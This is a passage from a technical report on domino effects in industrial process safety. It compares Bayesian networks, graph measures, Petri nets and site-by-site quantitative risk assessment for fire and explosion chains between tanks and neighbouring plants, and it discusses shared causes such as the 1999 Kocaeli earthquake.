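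A Bayesian network can also infer the likely cause of an observed event. In Rostami's model, a reported fire at tank D6 raises the probability that the chain began with an explosion at D1 from 17 per cent to 99.9 per cent, because his inputs make fire very unlikely to spread. An explosion at D1 has a 2 per cent probability of damaging tank D5, while a fire at D2, which stands next to D5, has a probability of about five in a million. However, 47 per cent of the 330 domino accidents in the 2014 survey began with a fire. The survey covers many kinds of site, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the fire inputs.

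Working backwards also exposed a mistake in the network. Rostami had placed D6 at the third level, so a fire there should have meant that the accident had certainly reached that level, but the calculated probability was only 0.287. The most likely route was a blast from D1 that damaged D5 directly, without any accident at D2 or D4. After Rostami moved D5 to the secondary units, the probabilities were consistent. Working backwards is a useful check, but the mistake also shows how much the analyst decides before the calculation starts.

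An ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so the analyst must choose whether fire passes from tank 3 to tank 4 or the other way. In the row of five tanks, fires at tanks 2 and 5 threaten tanks 3 and 4 equally. But if the arrow points towards tank 4, the network gives tank 4 a probability of 0.74 and tank 3 only 0.63. Reversing the arrow swaps the figures. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids this by repeating the diagram for successive steps, so that fire can pass from 3 to 4 in one step and from 4 to 3 in another. The two tanks then have the same probability. The steps in this example are stages of the accident, not fixed lengths of time.

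Both kinds of network become unwieldy on large sites. A tank exposed to ten others needs 1,023 probabilities, one for every combination of fires. A shortcut called noisy-OR treats each fire as a separate chance of ignition and needs only ten probabilities. For two fires of 40 kW/m² each, it gives a probability of 0.859, compared with 0.813 when the heat from both fires is added before calculating the probability. Khakzad considers this good agreement but wants further tests on larger cases.

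The two methods no longer agree when each fire alone is below the threshold, which is where synergy is most important. Two fires of 10 kW/m² each have a probability of zero by Khakzad's rule, so noisy-OR also gives zero for the pair. Adding the heat first gives 20 kW/m² and a probability of 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

### Graph measures

*Application of graph theory to assessing the vulnerability* (2021) describes Bayesian networks as too slow and error-prone for plants where tens or hundreds of units could take part in a domino effect. A simpler approach keeps the diagram of units and possible routes but replaces the probability tables with measures of each unit's position. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 review, describe three such measures:

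- *Out-closeness* reflects how few steps an accident needs to get from a unit to all the others.
- *In-closeness* reflects how few steps an accident needs to reach the unit from the others.
- *Betweenness* is the share of shortest routes between other units that pass through it.

The row of five tanks shows how these work. A fire at tank 3 is 1 step from tanks 2 and 4 and 2 steps from tanks 1 and 5, a total of 6 steps. From tank 1, the total is 10. Tank 3 also lies on the shortest route between four of the six pairs of other tanks, while tank 1 lies on none. Tank 3 is therefore the most important to protect. The dynamic Bayesian network in Khakzad's tutorial leads to the same conclusion, since tank 3 has the highest probability of burning when a fire is equally likely to start at any tank. Khakzad says that fireproofing the most vulnerable tank, or keeping it empty, disrupts the domino effect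 more than doing the same to any other tank.

Analysts can weight the links, for example by the strength of the heat. *Using graph theory to analyze the vulnerability of process plants* (Khakzad and Reniers, 2015) found that closeness and betweenness could identify critical units, and that a closeness score for the whole diagram could identify the most vulnerable of several layouts. It checked these results with a Bayesian network. *Vulnerability analysis of process plants subject to domino effects* (Khakzad, Reniers and colleagues, 2016) made a similar check with a dynamic Bayesian network, then applied the measures to a real plant's layout.

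Graph measures rank units but don't give a frequency that an authority could compare with a risk limit. They also depend on which links the analyst draws. If each of two fires would give a tank only 10 kW/m², a diagram based on a threshold of 15 kW/m² would link neither fire to the tank, so the tank would look safe even though the two fires burning together would exceed the threshold. Chen and colleagues' review sensibly suggests using graph measures to find the critical units quickly and a Bayesian network to calculate the probabilities along the most important route.

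### Time and burnout

Neither of these approaches shows how many minutes a fire crew has. Chen, Reniers and Khakzad cite accidents such as the 2009 fire at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico as a reason to model how domino effects develop. A vapour cloud exploded there while a tanker was unloading petrol. The fires lasted about 60 hours and seriously damaged 17 of the terminal's 48 tanks.

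A *dynamic graph* is a series of diagrams, each showing which units are burning and which are heating up at a given moment. In *An innovative methodology for quickly modeling the spatial-temporal evolution of domino accidents*, Chen, Reniers and Zhang (2018) combined a dynamic graph with an algorithm based on the shortest time to the next change. Whenever another unit catches fire, the model updates the heat reaching the rest and recalculates how long each has before it fails, its *residual time to failure*. This produces a timed sequence of accidents. The model can also start with several damaged units and allows for uncertainty in how soon the emergency response begins.

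In a simple example, three tanks of 1,000 cubic metres, A, B and C, stand close together, and a fire at A exposes B to 15 kW/m² and C to 10. The time-to-failure formula, with the slightly rounded constants that Amira and Innal use, gives B about 15 minutes and C about 24. When B fails, C has used up 63 per cent of its time to failure. If B's fire then adds another 10 kW/m², C is exposed to 20 kW/m², at which a tank lasts 11 minutes in all. The remaining 37 per cent therefore takes only 4 minutes, and C fails after about 19 minutes.

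If the crew relied on a model that stopped at secondary events, they would think they had 24 minutes to start cooling C. If they used a threshold of 15 kW/m², they would conclude that C needed no cooling. C does have the full 24 minutes if the crew can keep B from failing. Adding up damage this way is only approximate, because a tank's wall does not weaken at a perfectly steady rate.

A chain can also stop when a fire burns out. Amira and Innal use a burning rate for petrol of 0.055 kg per square metre per second. At that rate, a pool 5 cm deep burns for about 11 minutes, which B in the example would survive. A full tank 20 metres deep would burn for about three days. Ignoring burnout makes little difference for fires in large, full tanks, but it can badly overstate the danger from a shallow spill.

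*Developing an advanced dynamic risk analysis method for fire-related domino effects* (2020) adds a burnout state to a dynamic Bayesian network and lets the heat from each fire change over time. *A simulation method for the dynamic evolution of domino accidents* (2022) reports that the burning capacity of the tanks, synergy and the type of accident significantly affect how an accident spreads.

### Agents and Petri nets

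Another approach, Monte Carlo simulation, is to simulate an accident many times with random outcomes and count how often each sequence occurs. In the agent-based version that Zhang and others published in 2018, each installation is an *agent*, a small program with its own state, such as intact or burning, and rules for how it affects the others. The routes an accident can take emerge from these rules, so nobody has to draw them in advance. According to Chen and colleagues' review, the model can handle later levels of spread and their timing, but it takes an enormous amount of computing time for realistic clusters of many installations.

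Amira and Innal use a *Petri net*, a diagram that combines states and events. Circles called places represent states, such as "tank 2 intact" or "tank 2 on fire". Bars called transitions represent events, and tokens move from place to place as the events occur. A transition can require tokens in several places at once, which makes it easy to represent two fires heating the same tank. It can also include a fixed or random delay.

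Their case study has three tanks in a row, each 40 metres across and 20 metres high. Tank 1 leaks once in 200,000 years on average, and the leak ignites 70 per cent of the time. They simulated ten billion histories of 1,000 years each and compared the results with three conventional methods, a bow-tie diagram, a fault tree and a Bayesian network. All three gave the same figures:

| Sequence | Petri net (per year) | Other three methods (per year) |
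|---|---|---|
| Fire at tank 1 | 3.4999 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5000 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tank 1 to tank 2 | 9.951 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.947 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Tank 1 to tank 3 | 2.125 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.122 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Tank 1 to 2 to 3 | 1.510 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.491 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tank 1 to 3 to 2 | 6.33 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.35 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The rarest sequence would have occurred only about 630 times in the ten billion histories, which helps to explain why simulating rare events is so slow. Only about one history in 290 included a fire, so most of the effort went into histories in which nothing happened. Starting every history with tank 1 already on fire would have given the same precision with about 35 million histories.

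Amira and Innal rate Petri nets "excellent" for representing time and for scaling up to large sites, but their case study tests neither claim. It has only three tanks, and once tank 1 leaks, every later event in the net is immediate, so the model leaves out the time a tank takes to heat up and never lets a fire burn out.

### Agreement between models and evidence from accidents

The close match between the four methods is a good sign that Amira and Innal built their net correctly. It is only weak evidence that the frequencies are right, because all four methods multiply the same probabilities. For instance, the frequency of the sequence from tank 1 to 2 to 3 is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.00284 × 0.015.

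Those probabilities can matter far more than the choice of model. Tank 2 receives about 17 kW/m² from a fire at tank 1, and by Amira and Innal's figures it would last about 7 minutes. Yet they put its probability of catching fire at 0.0028, which means it would survive about 997 of every 1,000 such fires. Few emergency services could protect a tank that reliably in 7 minutes.

Chen and colleagues' review describes a later probit model, by Landucci and others, based on the time needed to start the emergency response. A tank that would last 5 minutes in a fire has a 90 per cent probability of failing, and one that would last 20 minutes has a 10 per cent probability. (The review prints these percentages the other way round, which would make a longer-lasting tank more likely to fail.) For a tank that would last 7 minutes, the model gives about 75 per cent. Fire would then spread from tank 1 to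 tank 2 about once in 380,000 years, compared with Amira and Innal's figure of once in 100 million years. Amira and Innal conclude that the layout is acceptable by comparing their frequencies with typical limits of one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. With the later probit, the layout would fail the stricter limit.

A smaller problem is that Amira and Innal convert probits to probabilities with an approximate formula that is inaccurate for unlikely events. The normal distribution would give tank 2 a probability of 0.00017, about a seventeenth of their figure. The two problems bias the result in opposite directions, so their net effect is unknown.

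Comparisons of other models have a similar weakness, because they can reveal a calculation error but not a flaw in an assumption that all the models share. The graph measures of 2015 and 2016 were checked against Bayesian networks, and the 2020 method with burnout against graph theory. Khakzad, Reniers or both worked on the graph studies and on many of the methods used to check them. Amira and Innal acknowledge that a Petri net is difficult to validate, especially when an accident can spread in several ways.

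A real accident such as the one in Puerto Rico would be a harder test. Modellers could use the terminal's layout and contents to estimate each tank's probability of damage, then check whether the estimates were higher for the 17 damaged tanks than for the other 31. They would have to set their inputs before looking at the outcome. The test would still be imperfect, because the first explosion may have damaged several tanks at once and firefighters changed what happened afterwards. Modellers would also need to test fires that did not spread, because otherwise a model that exaggerated every danger would score well.

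### Choosing which fire to fight

Emergency planners can use these models to compare options even when the absolute frequencies are doubtful. Khakzad adds decisions and losses to the Bayesian network for the row of five tanks. Tanks 2 and 3 are burning, and the crew can work on only two tanks at a time. Foam on a burning tank reduces the heat it gives off by 60 per cent, and water on an exposed tank reduces the heat it receives by 30 per cent. Khakzad (2018) applied a dynamic network to the same kind of decision in oil terminals in *Which Fire to Extinguish First?*

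The table gives the expected number of further tanks lost under each option, calculated from the tutorial's inputs. The last column assumes that foam reduces the heat by only 50 per cent.

| What the crew does | Foam removes 60% of the heat | Foam removes 50% of the heat |
|---|---|---|
| Fights the fires at 2 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Fights 3 and cools 1 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Fights 3 and cools 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
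| Fights 2 and cools 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Fights 2 and cools 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Cools 1 and 4 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

With the original inputs, fighting both fires is clearly best, as Khakzad also finds. With slightly less effective foam, fighting the fire at tank 3 and cooling tank 4 is marginally better. The ranking is therefore also sensitive to the inputs, although the best option in both columns includes fighting the fire at tank 3, which has two more tanks beyond it.

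The best plan also depends on which company's tanks the crew is trying to protect. Suppose tanks 1 to 3 belong to one company and tanks 4 and 5 to its neighbour. If the first company's crew considered only its own tanks, it would fight the fire at tank 2 and cool tank 1, which in this model removes the danger to tank 1 completely. The neighbour could then expect to lose about one of its two tanks.

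## Why do assessments made one site at a time understate the risk of a cluster?

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA), the standard way to estimate the risk from an industrial site, combines the frequencies and consequences of possible accidents into measures such as individual and societal risk. It normally covers one site. Researchers have proposed ways to include domino effects since the early 1990s, but Necci wrote in 2015 that analysts still usually left them out because of the amount of calculation. If a primary event can reach *n* pieces of equipment, it can lead to as many as 2ⁿ outcomes, which is about a thousand for ten pieces and a million for twenty.

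### What drops out of a single-site QRA

An analyst assessing one site works through five steps:

1. List the site's stocks of dangerous substances and the ways each could escape. Singapore's environment agency, NEA (2024), expects the list to include the complete rupture of each vessel and a range of smaller holes.
2. Find out how often each release happens, usually from tables for each type of equipment. One widely used source is Uijt de Haag and Ale's *Guideline for quantitative risk assessment* (2005), a Dutch manual known as the Purple Book.
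3. Work out what could follow each release, such as an immediate fire, a delayed explosion or a drifting toxic cloud, and how probable each outcome is.
4. Calculate the heat, blast or gas concentration at each distance, and the probability that it would kill someone there.
5. Multiply and add up the results to get the individual risk at each point on a map and a societal risk curve for the site.

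Step 2 omits accidents triggered by a neighbouring site. A generic table gives the same rupture frequency to a tank beside another company's LPG spheres as to an identical tank in an empty field. Step 4 omits joint consequences because the usual models cannot handle several accidents at once, as Landucci, Antonioni and colleagues (2012) explain in *Probabilistic Assessment of Domino Effect Triggered by Fire*.

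Accidents that spread to a neighbouring site are easier to overlook. Suppose an explosion at a fuel depot breaks a chlorine tank next door. The depot's analyst should count the people in neighbouring buildings whom the blast would kill, but does not count those whom the chlorine would kill, because the tank is not on the depot's list. The neighbour's analyst lists the tank, but with a failure frequency that takes no account of the depot. Deaths from a chlorine release caused by the depot explosion therefore appear in neither QRA, even if both analysts follow the standard method correctly.

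In the Delft master's thesis *Collaboration on Safety in Dutch Chemical clusters*, Bom (2022) concludes that the conventional quantitative risk assessment (QRA) was not built for cluster-wide safety and proposes adding a loop to it. Whenever an accident could spread to another installation, the analyst adds that installation to the list, or raises its accident frequency if it is already there, and then checks what it could damage in turn. This requires information about equipment outside the company's fence, so Bom thinks neighbours would do better to work together from the start than to compare finished QRAs.

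A study of a whole industrial area can still understate the risk if the analyst just adds up the risks of the individual sites. Maschio, Mazzarotta and colleagues, in *Sviluppo ed approfondimento di metodologie innovative per la valutazione del rischio d'area*, an outline of an Italian research project on area risk, explain that most area methods were adapted from methods for a single source. Early area studies included a Dutch one of six plants, the British study of Canvey Island and its port, and the Italian ARIPAR project, which also covered the transport of dangerous substances. The method that grew out of ARIPAR treated each accident scenario as independent of the others, so it could show how the risks from several sites overlapped at a given house, but not how an accident at one site could cause an accident at another.

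### Two sites and a 5 per cent chance of spread

Suppose a fuel depot and a resin works stand side by side. Each has a major accident of its own once in 10,000 years, and an accident at either has a 5 per cent chance of causing one at the other.

Two separate QRAs give a total of 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002 expected site accidents per year. Accidents that spread from the neighbouring site add 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 per year at each site, which raises the total by only 5 per cent, to 0.00021.

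The frequency of accidents involving both sites changes much more. If the sites were independent, the probability of both having an accident in the same year would be 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. If accidents can spread, one at the depot reaches the resin works with a frequency of 0.000005 per year, and one at the resin works reaches the depot equally often. The combined frequency is 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years, which is 1,000 times the independent figure.

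If each site has its own accidents with frequency *f*, and each spreads to the other site with probability *p*, the number of site accidents rises by a fraction *p*. The frequency of accidents involving both sites rises from *f*² to about *f*² + 2*fp*, so the estimate that treats the sites as independent is too low by a factor of roughly 2*p*/*f*. This factor grows as the sites become safer. If both companies reduced their own accidents to one in 100,000 years, the independent estimate would fall a hundredfold, to one in 10 billion years, but the true frequency would fall only tenfold, to one in a million years.

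The factor of 1,000 still understates how far the separate QRAs underestimate the risk, because it counts two unrelated accidents even if they happen eleven months apart. A fire service is more interested in whether it will face both at once. Two independent accidents would happen within a week of each other only about once in 2.6 billion years. Domino accidents usually follow one another within minutes or hours, so counting only those within a week would barely reduce the one in 100,000 figure.

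### The effect on the societal risk curve

Suppose an accident at either site kills 10 people and an accident at both kills 20. The table compares three ways of assessing the pair. In the middle column, each operator has corrected its own accident frequency to include accidents triggered by the neighbouring site, but the two QRAs remain separate.

| | Two separate QRAs | Separate QRAs with imported accidents | One QRA of both sites |
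|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents killing 10 or more, per year | 0.0002 | 0.00021 | 0.0002 |
| Accidents killing 20 or more, per year | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

The curve from the separate QRAs stops at 10 deaths. Unrelated accidents at both sites in one year would still be two accidents with 10 deaths each. The curve for the pair is the same height up to 10 deaths, because the same number of accidents start, but it continues to 20 deaths at a frequency of once in 100,000 years.

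Correcting each site's accident frequencies for domino effects gives the right number of expected deaths but the wrong curve of frequency against deaths. For example, it counts one chain of accidents that kills 20 people as two separate accidents that kill 10 each, so small accidents look slightly too frequent and the large one is left out. Bagster and Pitblado's 1991 method made this kind of correction. Necci reports general agreement that such early methods could not describe all possible domino accidents.

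Adding the deaths from the two accidents may give too low a total, because the second accident could catch firefighters who came to deal with the first, or block the road people were using to leave. If an accident at both sites killed 40 people, the curve would extend to 40 at the same frequency.

Past accidents are consistent with this. Necci describes a study by Kourniotis and colleagues (2000) of 207 major accidents, of which about 39 per cent involved a domino effect. The domino accidents were more likely than major accidents in general to have killed many people. Part of this difference may reflect how accidents are reported, because investigators probably describe deadly accidents in more detail, and detailed reports are more likely to mention that an accident spread.

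### How analysts add domino effects to a QRA

*The assessment of risk caused by domino effect* (Cozzani, Gubinelli and colleagues, 2005) sets out a method that starts from an ordinary QRA. Maschio and colleagues argue for this order because the analysis of each plant has already produced most of the frequencies and consequences. The extra work is to find out which primary events could spread, how likely that is, and what would happen if they did.

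For each primary event, the analyst calculates the probability of every combination of damaged items, treating damage to each item as independent once the primary event has happened. If a fire would damage one tank with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, it damages only the first in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases, only the second in 8 per cent, both in 2 per cent and neither in 72 per cent. The frequency of each combination is its probability multiplied by the frequency of the fire.

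The method approximates joint consequences by adding the probabilities that a person at a given point dies in each accident in the chain, up to a maximum of 1. If a person has a 60 per cent chance of dying in the first accident and a 50 per cent chance in the second, the method gives a 100 per cent chance of death, whereas treating the accidents as independent would give 80 per cent. But it ignores synergy, for example when two fires that are each too weak to kill could do so together. Necci calls the approach an obvious oversimplification but considers it acceptable compared with the other approximations in a QRA.

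Cozzani and colleagues applied the method to several case studies and found that domino effects substantially changed individual risk, societal risk and the expected number of deaths. In *Quantitative assessment of domino scenarios by a GIS-based software tool*, Cozzani, Antonioni and Spadoni (2006) linked the method to a digital map so that the software could find possible targets from the plant's layout.

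### Results from industrial areas

The first large test was in the industrial area near Ravenna in northern Italy. Area risk studies had been under way there since 1995, and the safety reports of its many Seveso plants supplied most of the data. *Quantitative Assessment of Domino Effect in an Extended Industrial Area* (Antonioni, Spadoni and colleagues, 2008) examined how much domino effects added to the area's overall risk. *Application of Domino Effect Quantitative Risk Assessment to an Extended Industrial Area* (Antonioni, Spadoni and Cozzani, 2009) used newer models of equipment damage and concluded that quantitative risk assessment of domino effects is essential for identifying the critical equipment and deciding where to put protection.

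Antonioni, Tugnoli and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Assessment of Domino Effect*, improved the 2005 method's estimates of damage from jet fires and pool fires, applied them to an industrial area and reached the same conclusion. Cozzani, Antonioni and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative assessment of domino and NaTech scenarios in complex industrial areas*, extended the method beyond secondary events to include accidents triggered by natural hazards.

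Cozzani co-authored all of these studies too. Their finding that risk rises is close to inevitable, because the method adds accidents to an existing QRA and never removes any, so the calculated risk cannot fall. The useful results are how much the risk rises, where, and which equipment causes the increase.

### A hydrogen pipe beside ten ammonia tanks

Landucci and colleagues' 2012 case study covers a small part of a large industrial site. A hydrogen pipe 110 metres long and 10 cm across runs about 20 metres from ten pressurised tanks, each holding 56 tonnes of ammonia. If the pipe breaks and the hydrogen ignites, a jet fire hits the nearest tank and heats three others. The study derives each tank's probability of failure from its time to failure.

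| Tank | Heat received | Time to failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S101 | 74 kW/m², in the flame | 16 minutes | 17.6% |
| S102 | 50 kW/m² | 25 minutes | 4.6% |
| S103 | 25 kW/m² | 57 minutes | 0.06% |
| S104 | 12.5 kW/m² | 130 minutes | about one in a million |

Four tanks could fail in 15 combinations. Landucci and colleagues discarded those with a probability below one in 100,000, which left four: S101, S102, S103, and S101 and S102 together. In each case they assumed a failed tank released all its ammonia at once in a light wind and stable air, conditions in which a cloud disperses slowly.

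Including the domino effect hardly changed the area near the pipe where the individual risk was above one in 100,000 per year, but it enlarged the area above one in a million. The contour for one in 10 million reached about 300 metres from the pipe and took in many other facilities. Without the domino effect, the risk never reached that contour.

How often at least one ammonia tank would fail depends on which break caused the fire. The paper's text attributes the jet to a small leak, which its table describes as a hole only 1 cm wide, but a complete rupture is much more likely to send a strong flame 20 metres. With the published rupture frequency of once in 30,000 years, at least one tank would fail about once in 140,000 years. If the small leak were the cause, the figure would be about once in 21,000 years, which would be hard to reconcile with the almost unchanged contour near the pipe.

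The calculation also depends on a long fire. The pipe holds only half a kilogram of hydrogen, which would escape in less than a second if the pipe ruptured completely. The nearest tank would fail after 16 minutes only if the supply kept feeding the break for all that time. An automatic shut-off valve would prevent this chain, and an analyst who assumed one would calculate a much smaller effect.

The comparison probably exaggerates the increase for another reason. The map without domino effects seems to leave out spontaneous failures of the ammonia tanks, which an ordinary QRA of the site would include. If each of the ten tanks ruptured spontaneously once in a million years, there would be a rupture somewhere on the site once in 100,000 years, and there would already be some ammonia risk 300 metres away. On that assumption, the hydrogen fire would raise the frequency of a large ammonia release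 by about 70 per cent, which is a serious increase but less dramatic than the appearance of a new contour.

If the hydrogen pipe and the ammonia tanks belonged to different companies, separate QRAs could easily miss the risk of a pipe fire rupturing the tanks. The pipe's operator would find a fire dangerous only to people nearby, and might reasonably give it low priority. The ammonia company would use the generic rupture frequency for its tanks. Only a joint assessment would identify the pipe as a major source of toxic risk to the area.

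### Do the failure frequencies already include domino effects?

The strongest objection to adding domino effects to an assessment is that an analyst may count some accidents twice. Generic failure frequencies come at least partly from records of real failures, and some tanks have failed because something next to them was on fire. If the records include such failures, the generic frequencies already include an average amount of escalation.

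The share of failures caused by escalation may not be trivial. Kourniotis and colleagues found domino effects in 39 per cent of the major accidents they surveyed. In another survey that Necci describes, Ronza and colleagues (2003) found them in 108 of 828 port accidents, or 13 per cent. If each domino accident damaged exactly two units and every other accident damaged one, escalation would have caused between 12 and 28 per cent of the unit failures. This is only a rough indication, since the surveys were not designed to produce failure frequencies and a database may record only the first failure in a chain.

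The list of ruptures in NEA's guidance includes "hot failure/BLEVE", meaning a vessel that bursts after heating. An analyst who included a general frequency for hot failures and then added the neighbour's fires as a separate cause would count some of the same failures twice. To avoid this, the analyst would have to remove external fires from the general frequency, which requires knowing how the figure was compiled.

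A generic failure frequency is an average and does not describe any particular tank. If a quarter of recorded failures came from escalation, the generic frequency would be too high for an isolated tank and could be much too low for one surrounded by other companies' LPG. CEMHD5's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), a set of frequencies that HSE uses for land-use planning, states that HSE did not originally intend them for assessing safety reports, because they do not necessarily take account of every relevant factor.

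More importantly, double counting affects the frequency of accidents at each site but has little effect on the frequency of accidents at both. Suppose the figure of one accident in 10,000 years for each of the depot and the resin works already included imported accidents. Each site's own accidents would then happen about once in 10,500 years, and the expected number of site accidents would need no correction. But an accident at both sites would still happen about once in 105,000 years, rather than the 100,000 originally calculated, and the separate societal risk curves would still stop at 10 deaths. Double counting is therefore a reason to be careful when raising a site's accident frequency, but not a good reason to assess the sites separately.

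### Assessments that already include the neighbours

Some single-site assessments take account of accidents that start outside the site. In France, the hazard study for an industrial site that needs authorisation must list possible domino effects, including those that start at a neighbouring site, according to the technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur. French rules do not impose a particular method. Bom explains that in the Netherlands, a company that could be affected by a domino effect must find out whether its installations might fail and adapt its risk analysis. A company that could cause one must work out how far the effects would reach and share the information. Under the Italian procedure that Marrazzo and Ricchiuti describe, operators add domino scenarios to their ordinary ones.

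*Phast™ and Safeti for domino assessment*, by the software company DNV, gives an example in which three possible pool fires could affect a tank of liquefied natural gas (LNG). The analyst multiplies the frequency of each leak by the probabilities of ignition and of a wind that would carry the effect towards the tank. The three results add up to 0.0000442 per year, or about once in 23,000 years. This is how often the tank would be exposed to a fire, and ruptures would be less frequent. DNV recommends repeating the calculation for every sensitive item and every hazardous event, and much of this work is manual.

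These practices mainly deal with imported accidents. An analyst can also start from the source and count exported accidents. *Quantitative risk analysis for the Amerigo Vespucci (Florence, Italy) airport* considers the industrial accidents that a crashing aircraft could trigger, which an airport's analyst could easily treat as someone else's responsibility.

It is hard to tell how common good practice is. Antonioni and colleagues wrote in 2008 that safety reports and quantitative risk assessments usually paid little attention to domino effects, and Necci made a similar judgement in 2015. Both come from the group that developed the best-known alternative, so they had some interest in finding the usual practice inadequate. The French rules show that the omission is not universal. However, listing possible domino effects does not produce a joint societal risk curve, so a country can require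 every operator to consider its neighbours and still have no estimate of the cluster's worst accidents.

### Can cautious assumptions make up for the omission?

Analysts often make cautious assumptions. They may calculate the risk to an unprotected person who is always outdoors, or assume that a damaged tank loses all its contents. If such choices double the calculated risk near the depot and the resin works, a missing 5 per cent hardly matters.

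Cautious assumptions can sometimes cover the missing part of the societal risk curve too. If the analysts assumed 20 deaths from each single-site accident when the true number was 10, the two separate QRAs would show 20 deaths at a frequency of 0.0002 per year, which is 20 times the true frequency. An authority that used the curve to limit building nearby would restrict land more than necessary, even though the QRAs omitted the domino effect.

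General caution only works when the domino accident is not much worse than the accidents already on the curve. If the depot's explosion released a toxic gas and the accident at both sites killed 200 people, doubling the deaths from a smaller accident would not help. It also doesn't show where to put protection. In the hydrogen case, doubling the calculated risk of everything on the site would leave the pipe looking as unimportant as before.

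Cautious assumptions can also distort the domino calculation. Maschio and colleagues criticise methods that predict escalation from tables of thresholds, which they consider extremely conservative. In their example of a fireball from a propane tank, the area where deaths could begin depends on whether the analyst assumes that an adjacent tank also fails. They argue that an exaggerated domino effect could lead land-use planners to restrict large strips of land without scientific justification, with serious social consequences. Adding an unrealistic escalation probability to a cautious QRA may therefore give a less accurate result than leaving the domino effect out.

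### When the understatement is large

How much the omission matters depends on how often the neighbour has accidents, how easily they spread, and how much worse they make the outcome. The table applies the worked example's arithmetic to three invented pairs of sites.

| Pair | Own accidents per year | Probability of spread | Change in accident frequency at the exposed site | Both sites, through a domino effect |
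|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar sites far apart | 0.0001 each | 0.0001 each way | up 0.01% | once in 50 million years |
| Depot and resin works | 0.0001 each | 0.05 each way | up 5% | once in 100,000 years |
| Warehouse prone to fires beside a well-run gas store | 0.001 and 0.00001 | 0.05, from warehouse to store | six times as high | once in 20,000 years |

Omitting domino effects makes a negligible difference for the distant pair. For the gas store, a single-site QRA would understate even the store's own accident frequency by a factor of six, because five out of six of its accidents would start at the warehouse. Neither double counting nor ordinary caution is likely to make up the difference. The warehouse's share of the store's risk also rises as the store's own safety record improves.

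The risk also grows with the number of neighbours. If ten sites were all within reach of one another, and an accident at one had a 5 per cent chance of spreading to each of the others, it would directly cause 0.45 further accidents on average. The expected number of site accidents would therefore rise by 45 per cent, or more if accidents then spread to a third site.

A domino effect can be fairly frequent and still add little risk to people. If the exposed site holds a small stock of hazardous substances far from any houses, the second accident may destroy equipment without killing anyone. Leaving the domino effect out of the assessment would then matter to the company and its insurer but barely change the societal risk curve.

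The risk is hardest to assess when the probability of spread is uncertain. Suppose that the depot and the resin works were instead two stores of pressurised gas, where an explosion at either would expose the other's vessels to 20 kPa. The two published sets of blast constants give damage probabilities of 0.0003 per cent and 8 per cent. If damage always led to an accident, both stores would have one together about once in 60,000 years with the higher figure. With the lower figure, it would happen once in 1.7 billion years, which is rarer than unrelated accidents at both stores in the same year. Depending on the constants chosen, an analyst could therefore find that the separate QRAs miss the most important accident in the cluster or that they miss nothing worth recording.

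## How do earthquakes, floods and other shared causes differ from a chain of accidents?

A shared cause can make two sites fail without any accident passing between them. Moving two fuel depots further apart lowers the chance that a fire at one will reach the other, but it does little against an earthquake that shakes the whole region. The distance needed to protect sites from a shared cause depends on the hazard. A site on high ground a kilometre from a river may be safe from a flood that swamps its neighbour, while an earthquake can damage plants tens of kilometres apart.

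Some natural hazards rarely act as a common cause. Lightning, which Necci's thesis covers in detail, usually strikes one tank. If the strike starts a fire that spreads to the site next door, that is an ordinary domino effect, and distance between the sites reduces the risk.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose that a strong earthquake happens once in 1,000 years and breaks a tank at each of two sites with a probability of 5 per cent. Each site then has a failure from this cause with a frequency of 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year, or once in 20,000 years. The frequency of both failing is:

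0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000025 per year, or once in 400,000 years

If two sites had the same individual frequency but no shared cause, both would fail in the same year with a frequency of 0.00005 × 0.00005, or once in 400 million years. The earthquake makes the joint failure 1,000 times as frequent, and the two failures happen within minutes of each other.

The factor of 1,000 is 1 divided by the frequency of the earthquake. If a cause with frequency *f* makes each site fail with probability *p*, the joint frequency is *fp*². Treating the sites as independent gives (*fp*)², which is too low by a factor of 1/*f*, so the error grows as the shared cause becomes rarer.

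When two sites share a cause of failure, a quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of either site alone could be correct, because each site does fail once in 20,000 years on average. Unlike with a domino effect, the error appears only when someone combines the two results.

The calculation also assumes that, once the earthquake has happened, damage at one site is independent of damage at the other. But neighbouring sites often stand on the same soil and may have bought the same type of tank. If the two tanks always survived or failed together, both would fail once in 20,000 years, 20 times as often as in the example. Joint failures also become more frequent with more sites. With ten sites and independent damage, at least two would fail in about 9 per cent of the earthquakes, or once in roughly 12,000 years.

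### Kocaeli, 1999

An earthquake of magnitude 7.4 struck the industrial region around Izmit Bay in Turkey on 17 August 1999 and killed about 17,500 people. *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake* (Girgin, 2011) describes two large accidents on opposite shores of the bay.

At the TUPRAS refinery on the northern shore, fires started in three places at almost the same time. Containers falling from shelves started a fire in a chemical warehouse, which staff put out within half an hour. A second fire started when a 115-metre chimney collapsed on to a furnace and a pipe rack, breaking 63 pipes. In the tank farm, floating roofs bounced against the tank walls, and the sparks ignited four tanks of naphtha, a light, flammable oil product. On the southern shore, the earthquake damaged three tanks at the AKSA fibre plant, and about 6,500 tonnes of acrylonitrile, a toxic, flammable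 liquid, escaped.

The earthquake was a common cause, because neither site caused the accident at the other. But a chain of accidents then began inside the refinery. Seven hours after the earthquake, firefighters had put out the fires in two of the four naphtha tanks and had the other two under control. A flange at the bottom of one of the tanks then failed, probably weakened by the heat and the earthquake. The fire spread through an open ditch to another group of tanks, and six naphtha tanks burned out in all. It did not reach the ammonia tanks of the fertiliser plant next door, although this had seemed probable once the firefighters withdrew.

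### Chiba, 2011

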